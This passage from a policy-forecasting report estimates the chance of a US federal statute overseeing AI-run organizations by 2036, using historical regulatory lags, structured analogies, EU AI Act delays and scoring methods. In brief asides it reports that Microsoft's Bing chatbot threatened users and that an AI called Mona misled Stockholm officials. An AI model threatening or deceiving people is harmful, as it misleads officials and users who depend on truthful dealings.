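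The estimate was low partly by design. Davidson asked what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. The estimate therefore left out evidence about what the latest systems could do, and Davidson meant it as a starting point for others to adjust with such evidence.

The simplest version of the calculation, which treats each calendar year as a trial, goes wrong without such adjustments. In 2021 it gave a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. With the same inputs, it gives 2.6 percent at the end of 2026, because six more years have passed without success and fewer remain. The forecast therefore falls during the years in which AI improved fastest. Versions that counted computing power instead of years did better because computing power was growing quickly. They gave 15 percent with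 Davidson's central inputs, and 28 percent with a more optimistic first guess and a start in 2000.

A forecast of regulatory lag can go wrong in the same way. If it is based only on the number of years without a statute, its estimate of the yearly chance of a law will fall slowly even while committees hold hearings and AI-run organizations multiply. The historical rate is most useful early on, when there is little other evidence.

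### Forecasting with structured analogies

The tests so far involve few cases and no comparison group. Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007) reports a more controlled comparison using eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute, artists occupying a gallery, and two countries quarrelling over a dam. Experts read a disguised description of each conflict and chose one of three to six possible outcomes. Those who used their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for random guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time.

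An earlier version, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), describes the procedure:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation and, if possible, lists its possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
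4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule. In this study, the rule was to take the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

The last step matters because experts don't always follow their own analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies they had supplied. Those predictions were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

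Forecasts were also more accurate when the expert thought of two or more analogies (56 percent) rather than only one (38 percent). Accuracy reached 60 percent when an expert with several analogies also had direct experience of the closest one. Neither more years spent managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with others improved accuracy. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports a related study in which experts' confident forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and their hesitant ones 41 percent.

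Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies, and these were only 39 or 40 percent accurate, six or seven percentage points less than relying on the closest analogy. This is some evidence against giving railroads and radio the same weight in the twelve-case table as the cases that most resemble AI-run organizations. The evidence is thin, because the difference is small and based on eight conflicts.

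The 60 percent figure is also uncertain because it comes from 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and experts who described several analogies may have been more careful in other ways. The method beat unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts, but the gains varied widely. It raised accuracy from 50 to 92 percent for the dam but only from 0 to 8 percent for the takeover, and it lowered accuracy from 73 to 57 percent for the nurses.

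A larger problem for this report is that the experts had to predict what would happen, such as whether the takeover would succeed and at what price, but not when. Green and Armstrong searched for earlier evidence and found one relevant experiment, which did concern timing. In 1994, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked 123 people how long they would take to finish a computer assignment. Those asked to think of similar past tasks were twice as likely to finish within their own estimate. This supports using past cases to predict timing, but only for tasks that the forecaster controls and will finish soon.

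Forecasters could try structured analogies on the oversight of AI-run organizations with fairly little effort. The experts could be officials and lobbyists who worked on the Dodd–Frank Act, MiFID II or the AI Act. Nobody alive has direct experience of the railroad, trust or radio laws, so the procedure would favour recent cases.

### The record on construction projects

Most evidence for reference class forecasting comes from engineering. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers published between 2001 and 2025 and found generally positive results. A study of 420 public buildings in Turkey found that the method improved cost forecasts, especially before design work began, but that simple regression did better once detailed designs existed. Across 23 completed construction projects, the method was more accurate than two common alternatives,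 extrapolating from progress so far and simulating many random versions of a project. A related study found that this advantage depended on having past projects that closely resembled the new one.

The clearest null result is from a study of 110 transport projects in Iceland, which found that the road administration had no urgent need to adopt the method because its existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Two other studies are less favourable. A long case study of a large Danish public project found that the method did not improve the cost estimates. Among 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed, the method would have stopped some bad projects but also rejected some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

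Cantarelli and colleagues group the method's problems under four headings:

- **Politics and shared bias.** Teams produce most estimates for large projects, often under pressure from sponsors. If sponsors know that someone will raise their figure later, they can submit a lower one to begin with.
- **The size of the correction.** A rail budget needs an increase of 40 percent for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, and 68 percent for a nine-in-ten chance. Few governments will accept the larger figure.
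- **The choice of class.** Rare projects such as nuclear power stations may have too few precedents, and private companies may refuse to share their figures.
- **Overpromising.** Past projects can show how often known risks occurred, but not how likely an event is that nobody has imagined.

Politics and the choice of reference class are just as serious a problem for forecasts of regulatory lags. The size of the correction matters less, because predicting a later law doesn't require anyone to find extra money.

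The method's success with construction costs would be hard to repeat for the timing of laws, because it usually corrects an existing estimate. If a planner says a railway will cost $1 billion, and past railways cost 40 percent more than expected, the forecaster raises the figure to $1.4 billion. This works because planners tend to err in the same direction, and the Icelandic study suggests that the correction helps little when they don't. Legislatures publish no comparable estimate of when they will regulate something, and outsiders err in both directions. Manifold's users expected an American law too soon, and Branwen expected a European one too late.

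Regulatory lags vary more than construction times. According to the studies in the review, transport projects take on average 23 percent longer than planned and dams 45 percent longer. Central forecasts of regulatory lags often miss by a factor of two. A construction project also has an owner who has decided to finish it, whereas a legislature may never start on a law.

Feedback is also slower. A transport ministry completes many projects in a decade and can adjust its corrections as the results come in, but someone who forecasts a regulatory lag today may wait fifteen years for the result of that one forecast. The evidence is thin even for construction-like work outside engineering. An earlier review that Cantarelli and colleagues cite found no experimental and statistically validated research on the method beyond engineering projects.

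## Making the forecast and saying what it can be used for

A testable forecast needs a question that anyone could settle by reading the law. One such question is whether, by the end of 2036, a US federal statute will name organizations run by AI systems and empower an agency to inspect and halt them.

The forecaster must define the terms in advance. A law counts only if it applies to a company because AI systems make most of its operating and strategic decisions, however Congress words that condition. The agency must be able to demand records or enter the premises without first suing. It must also be able to order the company to stop, even if a court can later reverse the order. State laws, executive orders and laws that regulate only the developers of AI models don't count.

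These terms are demanding enough that the Sherman Act of 1890 would fail the equivalent test for trusts, because it created no agency and left enforcement to prosecutors and private lawsuits. The Radio Act of 1927 would pass the equivalent test for radio, because it created a commission that could revoke a station's licence.

A clear forecasting question can also measure the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by results in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy. The question about AI-run organizations has the opposite fault, since real oversight could arrive without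 meeting its terms. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT about four months after its release, using powers it already had. If an American agency did the same to an AI-run company, the question about AI-run organizations would still resolve as no.

### Three baselines and the start date

The earlier calculations give three estimates of the chance that a first statute passes within ten years. Starting the count in 2026 is an assumption, because people can reasonably disagree about whether Andon Market is AI-run. The table shows how earlier starts would affect the estimates. Each figure is the chance of a law by the end of 2036, given that none had passed by the end of 2026.

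| Method | 2026 start | 2025 start | 2022 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases with censoring | 18% | 18% | 36% |
| Constant hazard | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Full table, including EU laws | 25% | 25% | 45% |

With a 2026 start, the first and last rows differ because of one case, the EU's AI Act. Congress regulated two of eleven capabilities within ten years (radio and trusts), and the full table adds the AI Act, which makes three of twelve, or 25 percent. The constant hazard, which spreads Congress's laws evenly over all ages, also gives 25 percent, but the match is a coincidence.

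Moving the start to 2025, when the vending machine opened, doesn't change the estimates, because none of the twelve lags was 11 years long. A 2022 start, which would suit someone who regards AI-run organizations as one more use of generative AI, raises two of the estimates sharply, because several of the lags were 12 to 14 years long. If the lag instead begins with widespread use, and that comes in 2030, only six years remain and the estimated chance of a law based on the US cases falls to zero.

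All three methods estimate the chance of any first statute, including a weak one. If the lag for trusts ends in 1914, when Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, the Radio Act is the only law left within ten years, and the estimate falls from 18 percent to 9. One law is a poor basis for a percentage, but the forecast should clearly be lower if weak statutes don't count.

### What the EU's timetable adds

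Europe passed its AI statute early, but the most relevant rules have been delayed. The first bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The duties for high-risk systems, including AI that manages workers, were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved them to December 2, 2027. The Commission had proposed the wider package in November 2025, and the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties would have begun, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

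*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes its changes to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would apply the rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of the AI Act, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly bought itself time. The amendment did add one prohibition, on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or images of child sexual abuse.

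This evidence barely changes the forecast for an American statute, because Congress now has a foreign law to copy but also a foreign example of trouble with applying one. It points to a longer wait for working oversight. Even if the EU does not postpone them again, the AI Act's duties on managing workers will apply about three and a half years after the Act was adopted, nearly the same gap as for MiFID II.

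### What the American contest adds

American legislators spent much of 2026 debating whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A House draft reported in June would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set national standards for audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

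A Senate draft would go further by letting the government block the release of a model judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. It too would override state laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

None of these proposals, as described, concerns who runs a company. An official would learn little from an audit of a model about how Luna treats the staff at Andon Market. Blocking the model's release would affect all its users, when the problem might be one badly managed business. Even if Congress passed all the proposals, the answer to the forecasting question would probably still be no.

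Preemption could shorten or lengthen the wait. Companies facing different rules in each state have a reason to want a national law, and the lags were short for the two industries that sought one. The railroad precedent also suggests a shorter wait, since Congress acted within months of the Supreme Court's 1886 decision against state regulation. But a law that overrides the states and deals only with model developers could stop bills like Ohio's while giving Congress a reason to consider the matter closed. A three-year limit would reduce that risk, because Congress would have to return to the subject when the limit expired.

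The pace in Washington suggests a longer wait. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three proposals, none with a timetable for a vote: the Kennedy bill, a ban on superintelligence and a separate safety bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation. By the end of the month, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

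After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, a Democratic congressman tried to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). As with the flash crash, a visible failure led to a proposal for a narrow fix. The episode is weaker evidence that such a failure would lead to a general law.

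The November elections somewhat improved the odds of a federal standard. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the result could bring one. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must still survive a presidential veto.

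The veto has a limited effect on the ten-year forecast because the president's term ends in January 2029. If no law giving an agency such powers can pass in 2027 or 2028, all three baselines are close to 20 percent. The constant-hazard estimate falls from 25 to 20 percent, and the full-table estimate falls to 18 percent because its two-year lag is no longer possible. The estimate from the US cases stays at 18 percent because Congress passed none of those laws that early.

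### Activity is not oversight

The yearly chance of a federal statute does not seem to have risen as fast as the number of AI regulatory events, although the rise in events is the most tempting reason to raise the forecast. A hand-coded list of these events from 2015 to 2025 has 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release and 1.00 a month afterwards, nearly a sevenfold rise. If the yearly chance of a statute had risen in the same proportion, the chance of one by the end of 2036 would be 85 percent. But the same assumption gives a better than even chance that Congress would have passed a general law on generative AI by the end of 2026, and it didn't.

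The list includes regulatory events of every kind, so a statement of principles may count as much as a statute. Statistical tests on the data did not show whether public attention caused the rise in these events or merely grew at the same time. The rise still makes oversight of AI-run companies more likely, because legislators who are already working on AI are more likely to notice such companies, but its size is very weak evidence of how much more likely.

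Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, distinguishes between what regulators do, how regulated companies behave, and whether the underlying problem shrinks. Counts of laws and strategies measure only what regulators do. Counts of voluntary programmes can greatly overstate oversight, because a programme with no means of enforcement or implementation does not provide any. Gary Marchant, who studies such programmes at Arizona State University, and his colleague Gutierrez identified 634 for AI around the world, and only 30 percent publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation.

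These adjustments can't be added up precisely. The strict wording of the question would lower the estimate from 20 percent, while the new Congress, the state bills about AI managers and the general rise in activity would raise it. Keeping the estimate at 20 percent treats these factors as roughly balanced, but someone who gives more weight to the wording could reasonably choose 10 percent.

### Allowing for a break with the past

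The 20 percent holds only if Congress responds to AI-run organizations roughly as it responded to earlier capabilities. A forecaster who gives that a 60 percent chance still needs a figure for the other 40 percent. If *a* is the chance of a law when history does not apply, the overall chance is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × *a*.

Someone who expects AI-run companies to lobby and sue so effectively that no bill survives would choose a low value of *a*. Someone who expects them to spread so fast, or fail so publicly, that Congress can't ignore them would choose a high one. With *a* at 10 percent the answer is 16 percent, and with *a* at 90 percent it is 48 percent. The twelve cases can't be used to choose *a*, because *a* describes what happens if those cases are a bad guide.

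The next table compares this choice with the statistical ones. The last column shows how far each change moves the overall chance.

| Input | Low value | High value | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases or full table | 18% | 25% | 4 points |
| Law with agency powers or any first statute | 9% | 18% | 5 points |
| 2026 or 2022 start, US cases | 18% | 36% | 11 points |
| 95% interval for the constant hazard | 12% | 43% | 19 points |
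| Chance of a law if history does not apply | 10% | 90% | 32 points |

Years of archival work could narrow the first four rows without changing the last. The weight on history is also a judgment, and it matters most when *a* is high. With *a* at 90 percent, lowering the weight from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the answer from 34 to 62 percent. With *a* at 10 percent, the same change lowers the answer only from 18 to 14 percent.

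The range from 16 to 48 percent shows how the forecast changes when only *a* varies, so it is not a prediction interval. A reader who rejects the weight of 0.6 could get a forecast outside that range. A forecaster who needs a single number and has no reason to favour either extreme could set *a* at 50 percent, which gives 32 percent.

### Reporting, updating and scoring

The forecast is most useful when reported with its parts: a 20 percent probability if Congress behaves as it has before, a 60 percent chance that it will, and a stated guess for the case where it doesn't. Readers who disagree with one of these numbers can replace it and recalculate. If only the 32 percent is reported, it looks like a measurement, and readers can't tell that the guess contributes the most to it.

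Time alone will settle part of the disagreement. If the yearly chance of a law is constant under each view and five years pass without one, a forecaster who began with *a* at 90 percent would raise the weight on history from 60 to 81 percent. The forecaster would then put the chance of a law in the remaining five years at 22 percent, down from 48 percent for the whole ten. A forecaster who began with *a* at 10 percent would put that chance at 8 percent, down from 16 percent.

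News should usually change the forecast more than the passage of time does. If a House committee approves a bill that meets the terms of the question, the better reference class is bills that have reached that stage, and the history of railroad regulation hardly matters any more. A financial crash caused by AI-run companies would also justify a large change in the forecast, given how quickly Congress acted after the crashes of 1929 and 2008.

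At the end of 2036, the forecaster can score each forecast with the squared-error penalty, also called the Brier score. If there is no law, the penalty is 0.03 for a forecast of 16 percent and 0.23 for one of 48 percent. If there is a law, the penalties are 0.71 and 0.27. One outcome can't show which forecast was better reasoned.

Scoring works even less well for very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Telling them apart would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. Forecasts between 16 and 48 percent avoid that difficulty, but they still can't be scored for ten years.

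A forecaster can shorten the wait by adding questions that settle sooner. Will a congressional committee hold a hearing on AI-run companies by the end of 2027? Will any state forbid AI systems from serving as company officers by the end of 2028? Will the EU's postponed duties apply on December 2, 2027? If a forecaster does badly on these questions, their forecast for 2036 deserves less trust.

Another possibility is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people may stay close to the last published median where evidence is scarce.

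### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Writing about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that some probabilities are too poorly founded for governments to use. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgment. Car insurers can use records of many similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts. Nobody has relevant past cases or a reliable theory for estimating the risk of extinction from AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records.

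They connect this to political legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could accept, and a number without a sound reference class is not such a justification. The danger is greatest when the possible loss is so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify drastic measures.

In the forecast for AI-run organizations, the objection weakens the value of *a* much more than the twelve lags. The lags are a weak reference class, but they record how legislatures responded to new capabilities. Such responses are closer to geopolitics, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting methods have worked, than to human extinction. They also see a role in policy for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. But *a*, which affects the forecast more than anything else, has no reference class by definition, so it is the kind of number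 they object to.

The usual reply is that waiting also relies on a forecast. A government that postpones action until the evidence improves assumes that the harm in the meantime will be tolerable and that it can act quickly once it has to. The historical record gives little support to the second assumption. A reader commented under the essay that forecasts too unreliable to justify restricting AI also can't show that restrictions are unnecessary, which the essay asserts.

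Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that a high standard of proof for regulation can keep the evidence from appearing, because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to help people find and study the risks.

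Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a strong argument against banning AI managers on the basis of a figure like 32 percent. The argument is much weaker against a requirement to record which decisions an AI system made, because keeping those records costs little and would supply evidence that both sides lack. Record-keeping also fits their advice to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

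### Decisions the record can inform

Some decisions are the same for any forecast between 16 and 48 percent. For example, an insurer that covers AI-run shops could spend $100,000 on its own monitoring, which will be useful only if no federal agency has the power to inspect the shops by the end of 2036. The chance of that is between 52 and 84 percent. Throughout that range, the monitoring is worth buying if it would then save more than about $192,000, and not worth buying if it would save less than about $119,000. If the saving lies between those amounts, the decision depends on the forecast, and the insurer needs a view on whether history applies.

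Across the whole range, there is a better than even chance that AI-run organizations will have no dedicated federal overseer by the end of 2036. Labour inspectors, tax offices, banks and city governments should prepare to work for years with only their existing powers. A licensing office could require every business to name a person who answers official letters and can switch the AI system off. That might have helped the Stockholm officials whom Mona misled.

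The record also supports writing deadlines into a law. OSHA finished its rules faster when it had a deadline, though the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. However, the EU postponed a deadline in the AI Act because the standards that companies needed weren't ready. A statute on AI-run organizations should therefore set earlier deadlines for the agency and the standards bodies, and include simple rules that take effect if either misses its deadline.

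The record can't support a specific date. Adding the median lag of 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, and adding the median of 29 years for Congress alone gives 2055, but the 80 percent interval from the lognormal curve runs from 2030 to 2084. A company that planned its first inspection for 2041, or a legislator who argued that there was plenty of time until then, would be relying on precision that the data don't have. A typical lag also doesn't show how long a legislature should wait. Few people would recommend waiting the 58 years that Congress took to set safety standards for cars.
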